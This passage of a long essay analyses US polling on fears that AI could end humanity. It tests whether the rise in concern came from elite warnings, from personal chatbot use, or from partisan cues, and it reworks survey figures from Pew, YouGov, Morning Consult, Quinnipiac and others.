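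The average estimate rose to 56.9% after the event. Most people (61%) gave the same answer as before, while 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. Prior knowledge made a clear difference.

| Heard or read about the arguments before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
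| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This is roughly what the acceptance part of Zaller's model would predict. Everyone in the hall received the message, so the people with the fewest considerations of their own changed their views the most. The fall in concern among experts is based on two people. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have learned more from the counterarguments, such as the point that language models learn from human writing and so may understand human values better than earlier systems.

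Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the paper, though the survey was anonymous and the paper lists its weaknesses. People may have felt they ought to report more worry after an hour of hearing why they should. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If people who found the talk unconvincing were more likely to leave before the second, the reported average rise is too high.

### Outside the experiment

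All these researchers measured opinions within minutes or hours of the warning. The Existential Risk Observatory acknowledges that it looked only at short-term effects and that a study following people over time is needed. In Zaller's model, such effects should fade as other considerations become fresher in people's minds.

Experiments also make people read things that they would otherwise skip. Few Americans went looking for warnings about extinction on their own. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after the pause letter and the CAIS statement. Suppose that 40% of the public had read as much alarming coverage as Hoes and Gilardi's participants did, and that it had raised the share who were concerned by 9 points among them. The national figure would then have risen by

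0.4 × 9 ≈ 4 points

and by 2 points once half the effect had worn off. YouGov's usual sample of about 1,100 could not have detected either change. So warnings can work in an experiment and still leave no visible trace in the polls.

The estimate could also be too low. People in the 2024 control groups had lived through the warnings of 2023, and many must already have heard that AI might end humanity, so the experiments measured only the effect of one more warning. The first warning may have had a larger effect because the idea was new, and if so, no experiment run after the spring of 2023 can measure it. Repeated coverage over several weeks might also have a larger effect than five headlines read in one sitting.

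On these figures, though, fading warnings can't explain much of the ten-point drop in YouGov's figure by the end of 2024. If warnings had added about four points, their fading could remove only those four, and the other six must have had another cause.

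## Did using chatbots make people more afraid?

Most Americans had never used a chatbot when YouGov asked them about the end of the human race in April 2023. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans have heard of ChatGPT* (2023) reports a survey of 10,701 adults on 13–19 March, in which 14% had tried ChatGPT and 42% had heard nothing about it.

Morning Consult got a higher figure in early April, when 33% of respondents said they had used an AI application in the past month and 16% said they used one at least weekly. Its question covered Google's Bard and anything else people thought of as AI, and its opt-in respondents were probably keener on software than Pew's randomly recruited ones. By July, 18% of adults had used ChatGPT, according to Pew Research Center's *Most Americans haven’t used ChatGPT* (2023).

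Even if every one of Pew's 14% had been concerned about extinction, 32 of the 46 points in YouGov's total would have come from people who hadn't tried ChatGPT. YouGov's own results suggest that use mattered less than that. Among people who never used AI tools, 37% were concerned. If the tools caused the whole difference between users and non-users, then without them everyone would have been at 37%, and the tools would account for

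46 − 37 = 9 points

or about a fifth of the total. The true effect could be larger only if the people who took up the tools had been calmer than everyone else beforehand.

Using chatbots also can't explain much of the 11-point rise in worry that Monmouth University found between 2015 and January 2023. Even if 14% had already tried ChatGPT by January, and trying it raised their worry by 26 points (YouGov's gap between frequent users and never-users), the national figure would have risen by less than four points.

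Chatbots may have alarmed people who never used one but saw them on television or heard about them from their children. If so, those people were reacting to the news and to each other, which is hard to distinguish from following elites.

### Users and non-users

The main evidence that chatbots frightened people comes from YouGov's second April poll, in which 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned, compared with 37% of people who never used them. YouGov did not publish the size of the two groups. If they were in the same proportion as Morning Consult's weekly users and non-users, there were about 160 users and 670 non-users, and the margin of error on the gap is about 8 points, or 11 after allowing for weights. The 26-point gap is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance.

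Age alone could produce such a gap. In Morning Consult's poll, 49% of adults under 35 had used AI in the past month, against 12% of those 65 and over, and younger people were also more concerned in YouGov's poll. The table illustrates this with an invented sample of 1,000 people. It assumes that using a chatbot doesn't change anyone's level of concern, so users and non-users of the same age are equally concerned. The 60% and 30% are YouGov's figures, and I made up the rest.

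| Age | Share concerned | Users | Concerned users | Non-users | Concerned non-users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 60% | 120 | 72 | 80 | 48 |
| 30–64 | 45% | 180 | 81 | 420 | 189 |
| 65 and over | 30% | 10 | 3 | 190 | 57 |
| All | 45% | 310 | 156 (50%) | 690 | 294 (43%) |

Users are younger than non-users, and that alone would make them nearly eight points more concerned. But the gap YouGov found was more than three times as big. Frequent users are probably younger than other users, which would widen the expected gap somewhat. Age is still unlikely to explain all of YouGov's gap, since a group made up entirely of under-30s would have been 60% concerned, not 63%.

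YouGov's questions about other causes of extinction are a useful check, because using a chatbot wouldn't make people more afraid of asteroids. People who never used AI were also less concerned about some of these other causes. The two groups were about equally concerned about nuclear weapons (69% of never-users and 70% of frequent users). Young and old people also agreed about nuclear weapons, but they differed about as much on asteroids, climate change, alien invasion and infertility as they did on AI. Users and non-users seem to have differed partly in how easily they could imagine humanity ending, whatever the cause.

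Careless respondents who say they use everything and worry about everything could also inflate the gap. They are probably not the main cause, because they would also have raised the frequent users' figure for nuclear weapons.

### People with no opinion

Non-users are more likely to have no opinion, which makes them look calmer than they are. The table gives Morning Consult's results on whether AI could pose an existential threat to humans. The last column excludes people who answered "don't know".

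| Use of AI in the past month | People | Concerned | Unconcerned | Don't know | Concerned, of those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least weekly | 355 | 70% | 25% | 5% | 74% |
| At least once | 732 | 68% | 26% | 6% | 73% |
| Never | 1,471 | 60% | 23% | 17% | 72% |

Users were more likely than non-users to be concerned and also slightly more likely to be unconcerned. Among people with an opinion, the gap in concern almost disappears. YouGov found a similar pattern in views on pausing AI development. Frequent users were at least as likely as other Americans to support a pause, more likely to oppose one, and much less likely to be unsure. If YouGov's two groups had the same shares of unsure people as Morning Consult's weekly users and non-users, excluding those people would shrink YouGov's 26-point gap to about 22 points.

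Morning Consult's gap still deserves some weight. The firm asked whether *existing* AI tools could pose an existential threat and offered no "don't know" option. Among past-month users, 66% said yes, against 58% of non-users, the same eight-point gap as in the table. Age can't explain the gap, because concern about an existential threat was about the same at every age in this poll.

### Hearing about the danger

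People who try new software often also read about it. Morning Consult asked people how much they had heard about artificial general intelligence and about the "singularity", the point at which such an AI exceeds human intelligence. Of the 1,362 people it classed as aware of at least one of them, 71% were concerned about an existential threat, compared with 50% of the rest.

Awareness was much more common among users (88%) than among non-users (49%). Suppose that awareness affects concern and use does not. The expected level of concern is then

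users: 0.88 × 71 + 0.12 × 50 ≈ 68%

non-users: 0.49 × 71 + 0.51 × 50 ≈ 60%

which are the figures Morning Consult found. The reverse assumption fails. If only use mattered, aware people would have been about three points more concerned than the rest, when the real difference was 21 points.

This is some evidence that people were following elites and the news, but it is not decisive. Someone might try ChatGPT, be impressed, and only then read about machines that surpass us, in which case the chatbot partly caused their fear. Someone else might read the pause letter, worry, and then try ChatGPT to see what the fuss was about. Both would appear in a single poll as aware, concerned users, so we couldn't tell them apart.

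Monmouth, by contrast, found in both its polls that people who had heard more about AI were no more worried. But it asked how much people had heard about AI developments in general, which would include news of a better voice assistant. Having heard of machines that exceed human intelligence is closer to having heard the warning itself.

### Knowing a great deal about AI

Age probably also explains part of why concern was higher among people who told YouGov in late 2024 that they knew a great deal about AI (49%, against 36% overall). In August 2025, 34% of under-30s told YouGov that they understood what AI is "a great deal", compared with 5% of people 65 and over and 16% of all adults. If under-30s are a fifth of adults, they made up about 43% of the people who gave that answer (0.2 × 34 / 16).

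These ratings are also self-reported, so they measure confidence as well as knowledge. Among men, 20% said they understood AI a great deal, compared with 13% of women, and some of that difference may be bravado.

Under-30s, the age group most concerned about extinction from AI in 2023, trusted AI more and viewed it more favorably than older adults did in 2024. In March 2024, 49% of under-30s trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make unbiased decisions, a higher share than in older generations (YouGov, 2024). In late 2024, 53% of them thought AI's overall effect on society had been positive, compared with 31% of older adults. If using AI had frightened young people, they should have come to trust it and like it less than older people did. These results are easier to understand if their fear of extinction came from something other than their own use of AI.

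### More users, but not more fear

If using AI makes people afraid, the spread of chatbots since 2023 should have raised concern well above its original level. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that the share of U.S. adults who had used ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 44% in February 2026. By then, about half of adults used some chatbot, according to Pew's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026). In the same month, 63% told YouGov (2026) that they had used AI, though only 23% used it regularly.

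Concern about extinction fell until late 2024 and was only back near its old level in April 2026. During 2024, the share of Americans who had ever used AI tools grew from 51% in March to 59% in December, while concern slipped.

Suppose that taking up a chatbot really did move people from the never-users' 37% to the frequent users' 63%. Between March 2023 and February 2026, ChatGPT's users grew by 30 points of the adult population, which should have added

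0.30 × 26 ≈ 8 points

and taken concern to about 54%. The actual figure was nine points lower. Something else could have pulled concern down over those three years, or the people who adopted chatbots later may have reacted less strongly than the first ones. A machine that writes fluent prose may also have been unsettling in 2023 and ordinary by 2026. The last possibility would save the idea that chatbots caused some of the alarm in spring 2023, but it can't explain why concern rose again in 2025.

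The table compares, for each age group, ChatGPT use with the share who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, using figures from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

| Age | Used ChatGPT, 2023 | Used ChatGPT, 2026 | More concerned than excited, 2022 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 33% | 61% | 29% | 42% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 21% | 55% | 34% | 48% | 51% |
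| 50–64 | 13% | 37% | 43% | 59% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 4% | 19% | 45% | 61% | 59% |

Between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, general concern about AI rose by 16 points among Americans aged 65 and over, of whom 4% had used ChatGPT. It rose by 13 points among those under 30, a third of whom had used it. Personal experience of chatbots therefore does not explain the rise among older Americans.

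After 2023, there is no clear link between chatbot use and concern about AI. Use grew most among people aged 30 to 49, by 34 points, and their concern rose by 3. Among those aged 50 to 64, use grew by 24 points and concern fell by 12. Only the under-30s fit the idea that using chatbots makes people more worried. Their use rose by 28 points and their concern by 13, but Pew links their wariness to jobs. In June 2026, 73% of them expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 61% two years earlier.

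The comparison is rough. Pew changed its question about ChatGPT in 2026, so part of the growth may come from the new wording, and general concern about AI is different from concern about extinction. Young people were the least worried on Pew's question in 2023 and the most worried on YouGov's.

### Studies of several influences at once

Li, Zheng and Xu (2025), in *Ingredients of “a confusing cocktail”*, surveyed 981 American adults to compare how well trust, ways of coping with a perceived threat from AI, media use and knowledge predicted their opinions of AI. Trust in AI companies and in science was the best predictor, followed by coping, media use and knowledge. People who knew more about science had more negative views, while people who used social media or liberal news outlets more had more positive ones.

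The result for news runs against the idea that following the media made people uneasy. But the study measured people's general opinion of AI, not whether they feared extinction, and its four predictors did not include personal use of AI. It is also less impressive than it sounds that trust ranked first, because people who trust AI companies already have a good opinion of a large part of the subject.

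*Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), another study of American attitudes, combined answers about eight worries into one scale. The worries included an AI robot recommending cancer treatment and AI phone calls that trick people out of their social security numbers. The scale's reliability was 0.87, where 1 would mean that the answers moved together perfectly. So people who had one worry usually had the others, even ones as different as cancer treatment and phone fraud. This is more evidence that polls pick up a general feeling about AI.

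*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) instead followed the same 114 people for more than a year. They rated themselves as increasingly dependent on AI, but their negative attitudes towards it weakened, from 3.45 to 3.17 on a five-point scale, and only 23% ended more negative than they started. Positive attitudes weakened too, from 3.84 to 3.65. Perhaps AI was becoming a routine part of their lives, and they felt less strongly about it either way.

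That is the opposite of what we would expect if using AI made people afraid. But the study was small and had no comparison group. Participants had presumably been using AI before the first survey, so we can learn little from the results about how a first conversation with ChatGPT affected people in the winter of 2022–23.

Nobody seems to have published a study that measured concern about extinction before and after people first used a chatbot. Pew could have come close, since it asked members of its standing panel about ChatGPT in both March and July 2023. The comparison would need people who started using it between the two surveys and people who still hadn't. Suppose, as an invented example, that concern rose from 40% to 48% among the new users and from 40% to 46% among the others. The chatbot could then explain only two of the eight points, because concern also rose by six points among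 people who had never used one. Even those two would be uncertain, since the new users chose to start and something else may have changed for them at the same time. Giving a random group of non-users access and asking everyone the same questions a few weeks later would remove that doubt, but it is too late to do this with people who have never heard of ChatGPT.

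## Whose lead could the public have followed, and did opinion divide by party?

In 2023 neither party had a view on AI extinction risk, so Americans could not follow their party's lead. The warnings came from scientists and company heads. At a Senate hearing that May, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal both treated AI as a danger.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, disagreed with Hinton and Bengio, with whom he had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. He dismissed the idea that AI threatened human survival. Voters who knew about the disagreement still could not use party loyalty to choose a side, since none of the three spoke for a party. These voters could only go by which message they heard more often, or who seemed more honest.

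### Republicans and Democrats in 2023

Democrats and Republicans were about equally worried about AI. In the AI Policy Institute's poll of July 2023, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans were concerned about a threat to the existence of the human race, according to The Hill. If each party had about 400 of the 1,001 voters, the 3-point gap is within the margin of error for the difference, which is about 6 points. In Elsey and Moss's April poll, support for a pause in AI research did not vary by party, although Democrats were more supportive of a federal regulator.

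Where a clear gap appeared, Republicans were more worried. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of May 2023, 70% of Donald Trump's 2020 voters agreed that AI could put humankind's future at risk, compared with 60% of Joe Biden's. No Republican leader was warning about extinction more loudly than the Democrats were, so Trump voters' greater worry can't have come from their party. They were probably already warier of AI. In 2021, when Pew first asked about AI in daily life, 45% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited.

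Zaller's model predicts this rough agreement between the parties, but so does almost every other explanation. Films and chatbots aren't tied to a party, and people who were uneasy about machines in 2015 could have belonged to either one. The lack of a party gap therefore rules out only the idea that Americans were copying their own party in 2023, and they could still have been copying scientists.

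### Would people follow leaders they distrust?

Company heads would be odd people for the public to follow, since most Americans don't trust them. The Hill reported that 82% of voters in the July 2023 poll did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves. In September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans how much they trusted the leaders of AI companies. 45% said not at all, 29% said "not so much", and only 3% said a lot. The two polls asked different questions, so the fall from 82% to a combined 74% doesn't mean trust improved.

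Distrust need not stop people from believing a warning, however. A car maker who says his cars are safe convinces nobody, but one who says they are dangerous probably has a reason. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is a serious danger to humanity. She also thinks that a company head would say so publicly with a probability of 30% if it were true, and of only 5% if it were false, because saying it could cost him money. (All these numbers are invented.) After hearing his warning, she should put the chance of danger at

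(0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 40%

A campaigner has less to lose by raising the alarm. If a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, and that a campaigner would warn of it with a probability of 90% if it is and 60% if it isn't, his warning should raise her estimate only to about 14%.

This depends on her believing that the warning goes against the speaker's interest, and she may not. Talk of extinction makes a product sound powerful, and it could lead to rules that only large companies can afford to follow. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that the company head would give the warning even if there were no danger, her estimate after hearing him is also 14%.

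The closest thing to a test is Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In late July 2026, Engagious, a firm that tests political messages on focus groups, played a script to groups of conservatives and liberals, who turned a dial to show how they felt as they listened. The script argued that catastrophe was a real possibility because Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not, even though Musk had campaigned for Trump in 2024.

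In August, Engagious replaced the three men with the story of the break-in at Hugging Face, which most participants had never heard of. The firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect", and many participants were horrified, but it gives no figures, and focus groups are small. The second script also differed in other ways, such as including an admission that the danger sounded like Hollywood. The comparison suggests, but doesn't prove, that an incident persuades conservatives better than a chief executive does.

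Distrust could also make people concerned about AI without anyone warning them. Someone who thinks that reckless people run the AI companies has a reason to fear what they build, whatever the companies say about it. That would help explain another Quinnipiac result from September 2026, when 86% of Americans supported making the companies meet independent safety standards even if it slowed AI development, and 9% opposed this.

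### Was the public ahead of its leaders?

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw one of the 2023 polls as a sign that elite and popular opinion about AI were diverging. If he was right, the public can't simply have been following elites, though this depends on which elites he meant. Several heads of AI companies signed the CAIS statement, saying they shared the public's fear of extinction, but continued to build the technology. Most politicians had said nothing on the subject.

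Some survey evidence exists for local politicians. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected officials of counties, towns and townships in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. In 2022, 37% expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be positive and 35% expected it to be negative. A year later, 22% expected a positive effect and 55% a negative one. The share who wanted the government to regulate AI rose from 56% to 74% overall and from 43% to 68% among Republicans.

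The public leaned towards worry before the officials did. At the end of 2021, Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those who were more excited by two to one, while the officials were still evenly divided the following spring. By the summer of 2023, both groups leaned heavily towards worry. This fits Clark's idea that leaders were behind the public, though Pew asked about feelings and Hatz and colleagues asked for a forecast.

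The public doesn't seem to have been following the officials' lead. Only 30% of the officials felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI, and most thought it unlikely they would have to make any in the next few years. The officials had more likely been hearing the same things as everyone else. The second survey took place just as Altman testified and the CAIS statement came out, and Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of ChatGPT's release from other influences that year.

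By 2026 there was a much wider gap between the public and the federal government. In a September Quinnipiac poll that offered four options for the pace of development, 30% of Americans wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. President Trump opposed slowing down and took a hands-off approach. But in a poll Politico reported in May, only 13% of his own voters wanted the government to stay out of regulating AI, and about three in four wanted either strict rules or broad principles for companies to work out.

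Voters also have not clearly favoured either party on AI. Fox News (2026) found in April that 51% of voters thought the Democrats would handle AI better and 46% the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. The Washington Times (2026) reported on an NBC News poll in which voters doubted both parties' ability to handle the problems AI will create. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported on an October survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago. In that survey, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few thought either party had an advantage on the issue.

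### Liberals and conservatives since 2023

By then, the parties no longer agreed. The table lists polls that asked about human survival and published results by party, ideology or past vote. The questions differ between polls, so the useful comparison is between the two sides within each row.

| Date | Pollster | Question | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Ipsos for Reuters | AI could put humankind's future at risk | 60% of Biden voters | 70% of Trump voters |
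| July 2023 | YouGov for the AI Policy Institute | Concerned about AI as a threat to the existence of the human race | 75% of Democrats | 78% of Republicans |
| 2023 | YouGov | Concerned about AI causing the end of humanity | 42% of liberals | 45% of conservatives |
| February 2026 | YouGov | Concerned that "a technology" will end the human race | 46% of Democrats | 37% of Republicans |
| September 2026 | Public First for Politico | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 72% of Harris voters | 61% of Trump voters |
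| 2026 | YouGov | Concerned about AI causing the end of humanity | 61% of liberals | 44% of conservatives |

The two YouGov rows for liberals and conservatives give the best comparison over time. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose by 19 points among liberals and fell by one among conservatives. If each poll included about 300 liberals, for an effective sample of about 160 after weighting, the margin of error for the liberals' change is about 11 points, so chance can't plausibly explain the rise. The 2023 figures probably come from the November poll, not April's. If so, YouGov was comparing 2026 with a time when concern had already fallen slightly since the spring.

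Pew has a longer series of polls and a randomly recruited panel, but its question is about AI in daily life. These are the shares who were more concerned than excited, from Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026). Both parties include independents who lean towards them.

| Year | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 45% |
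| 2022 | 38% | 31% | 45% |
| 2023 | 52% | 46% | 59% |
| 2024 | 51% | 46% | 55% |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | 50% |
| 2026 | 52% | 56% | 49% |

Between 2022 and 2023, concern rose by about the same amount in both parties, as would be expected when news reaches everybody and neither party objects to it. Overall concern has hardly changed since 2023 because a ten-point rise among Democrats offset a ten-point fall among Republicans.

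Most of the change came from liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans. Among liberal Democrats, concern rose from 45% in 2023 to 63% in 2026, almost exactly the increase YouGov found when it asked liberals about extinction. Concern fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans and stayed about the same among moderates in both parties.

Conservatives' general concern about AI fell sharply, but their concern about extinction did not. If extinction answers only reflected a general feeling about AI, both should have fallen. The timing may explain part of the difference. Pew asked its question in June 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in, while YouGov published its comparison in September, after a summer in which AI agents had attacked real companies.

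Clearer Thinking, an organisation that makes online tools for better reasoning, reported on an October 2025 study in which people's politics had no significant effect on their overall concern about AI. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reported a similar result from Pew's survey that June. But Republicans were the more worried party in 2023 and Democrats were by 2026, so the two must have been level at some point in between. A poll taken then would show agreement even though the parties were moving in opposite directions.

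### What party leaders said

During these years the parties' leaders also began to take sides. In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety. A few weeks later Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about the opportunities of AI rather than its safety. The administration then renamed the government's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Republicans could see from these moves that the administration favoured rapid development, but hardly any of this was about extinction.

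Party leaders began discussing extinction itself only in September 2026. Bernie Sanders, the left-wing independent senator from Vermont, proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, and Trump rejected the idea, saying America should lead the AI race, according to The Blaze. Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, called on Congress to "pump the brakes".

Leaders did not split cleanly along party lines. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* describes a forum in Washington on 15 September where the main speakers were Sanders and Steve Bannon, a far-right former adviser to Trump. Sanders said there that Congress had been "asleep at the wheel" under both parties. A conservative who followed Bannon would have heard something quite different from one who followed Trump.

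### The Politico poll

Public First interviewed 2,064 adults for Politico on 13–15 September, during this argument. The Blaze, a conservative news site, broke the results down by 2024 presidential vote.

| Answer | All adults | Harris voters | Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| There is a significant risk of it | 20% | 26% | 17% |
| There is a moderate risk of it | 26% | 29% | 27% |
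| Companies should pause AI development | 48% | 58% | 44% |
| Development should continue | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Don't know whether to pause | 22% | 13% | 16% |

The first three rows add up to 63% of adults, 72% of Harris voters and 61% of Trump voters who saw at least a moderate risk. If the poll included about 700 voters for each candidate, the margin of error for the 11-point gap is about 5 points, or 7 after allowing for weighting, so the gap is probably real. But nearly all of it comes from Harris voters choosing "significant" more often, and Trump voters were just as likely to expect near-certain destruction.

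It's hard to know what these answers mean as probabilities. In the same firm's March 2023 poll, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 1%. People may have become far more pessimistic since, but many who picked "moderate risk" from a list of phrases would probably also have picked a small percentage from a list of numbers.

The two groups differed slightly more over what to do than over the danger, with a 14-point gap in support for a pause. Trump's voters were close to evenly divided, with 44% for a pause and 40% for continuing. If they had simply been following the president, few would have supported a pause. But two days in September was not much time for his remarks to reach people.

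People who had voted for neither Trump nor Harris were less likely to have an opinion. Among all adults, 22% had no answer on a pause, a higher share than among either candidate's voters. If two-thirds of the sample had voted for Trump or Harris, more than a third of the rest must have said they didn't know. These people hear the least from politicians, and they seem not to have settled on a side.

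### Were people following their leaders?

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and examined AI laws from Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They concluded that early AI laws won support from both parties because nobody had yet decided what kind of issue AI was. They identify four things that can divide the parties on a new issue: how people define the problem, which remedy they propose, who speaks for it, and which existing policy area it becomes part of.

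Early campaigners could choose an area where the parties were not already fighting, which Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping". For example, legislators can treat an insurer's algorithm as a technical pricing issue or as a racial justice issue, and the second is much more likely to divide them. Cooperation between the parties became harder as AI became tied to issues already associated with one party and as the proposed remedies became tougher. Only about 2% of the legislators Jacobson and colleagues contacted took part in the survey, so those who did may have been unusually interested in AI.

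The debate over AI extinction risk followed a similar path. The CAIS statement asked for no particular remedy, and it came from scientists and company heads with no shared party loyalty. Sanders's bill proposed a very tough remedy, and Trump's reply made the question one of competing with other countries. In the AP-NORC poll, Republicans are more likely than Democrats to call competition with countries such as China highly important. Jacobson and colleagues' account suggests that the parties will divide first over remedies and only later, if at all, over the danger. Hatz and colleagues had already found this among local officials, who disagreed by party much more about policy than about what AI would do.

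The main evidence for cue-taking is that people at the ends of the political spectrum changed their views most in Pew's surveys. These people tend to follow politics most closely, and in Zaller's model a party's most attentive supporters change their views first. Trump may also have reassured Republicans while everyone else grew more worried. In mid-September 2026, 53% of Democrats and 45% of independents told YouGov that the risks of AI were very serious, but only 29% of Republicans did. Independents have no party leader to follow, so their answers may be closer to what Republicans would have said without one to follow.

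Earlier results also fit this reading. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, seven points more than two years before. That share rose 13 points among liberals, 11 among independents and 10 among Democrats.

The timing fits less well with cue-taking on extinction in particular. In February 2026, seven months before Sanders's bill, YouGov found Democrats nine points more likely than Republicans to be concerned that a technology would end the human race, though the question did not name AI. Leaders had not yet taken sides on extinction, so they can't have created the gap that way. But people could have absorbed their leaders' general attitudes to AI and applied them to extinction when a pollster asked.

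They could also have disliked whoever was in charge. The White House changed hands between 2024 and 2025, and Pew found that concern fell five points among Republicans and rose five points among Democrats. In March 2025, 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. The same share of Democrats as Republicans, 54%, trusted the European Union to do it, so Democrats did not object to government regulation in general. A Democrat who thinks Trump will let the companies do as they like has a reason to be more afraid of AI than she was under Biden, even if no Democratic leader tells her so.

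The Annenberg Public Policy Center came close to measuring this dislike in spring 2026, when it asked how Kamala Harris would have handled various issues as president. On regulating AI, 73% of Democrats thought she would have done better than Trump and 68% of Republicans thought she would have done worse. Opinion on the economy was more partisan, at 84% and 81%. About a quarter of all adults thought she would have regulated AI about as well as Trump has, twice the share who said so about the economy. So party loyalty already affects views of AI policy, but less than it affects views of older issues.

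In Annenberg's second wave, in June and July, party mattered much more for opinions of the government than for opinions of the technology. Among Democrats, 80% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 58% of Republicans. The parties differed by only five points on whether AI's impact on the country would be negative (41% and 36%). Similar shares of Democrats (20%) and Republicans (19%) had not used AI in the past month (Annenberg Public Policy Center), so their own experience with chatbots is unlikely to explain their disagreement over regulation.

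Dislike of the president can't be the full explanation, though. Trump was also president in 2018, when Zhang and Dafoe found Democrats more supportive of developing AI than Republicans. But by 2025, AI had become associated with him. Several heads of technology companies sat prominently at his second inauguration, and Sanders complained at the September forum that a handful of the richest people in the world were making nearly all the decisions about AI. Seeing this could have made a liberal who already distrusted billionaires more worried about AI, and a conservative less so.

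This makes it hard to separate the two explanations, since people often learn whom to dislike from the leaders they trust. Researchers could test for cue-taking by telling a random half of Republicans that Trump calls the extinction warnings a hoax, telling the others nothing, and then asking both halves YouGov's question. If the first half were much less concerned, that would show cue-taking. They could run the same test on Democrats with Sanders's bill. But most people have probably heard by now what Trump thinks of AI, so a small difference would not prove that his views had never mattered.

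Republican opinion on data centres moved in the direction of slowing AI down in 2026, while the president was arguing for the opposite. In Annenberg's surveys, the share of Republicans who opposed building new data centres in their area rose from 39% in February and March to 54% in June and July. This was a slightly larger rise than among Democrats, who went from 57% to 69%. Most respondents took part in both surveys, and opinion changed as much among them as in the overall figures.
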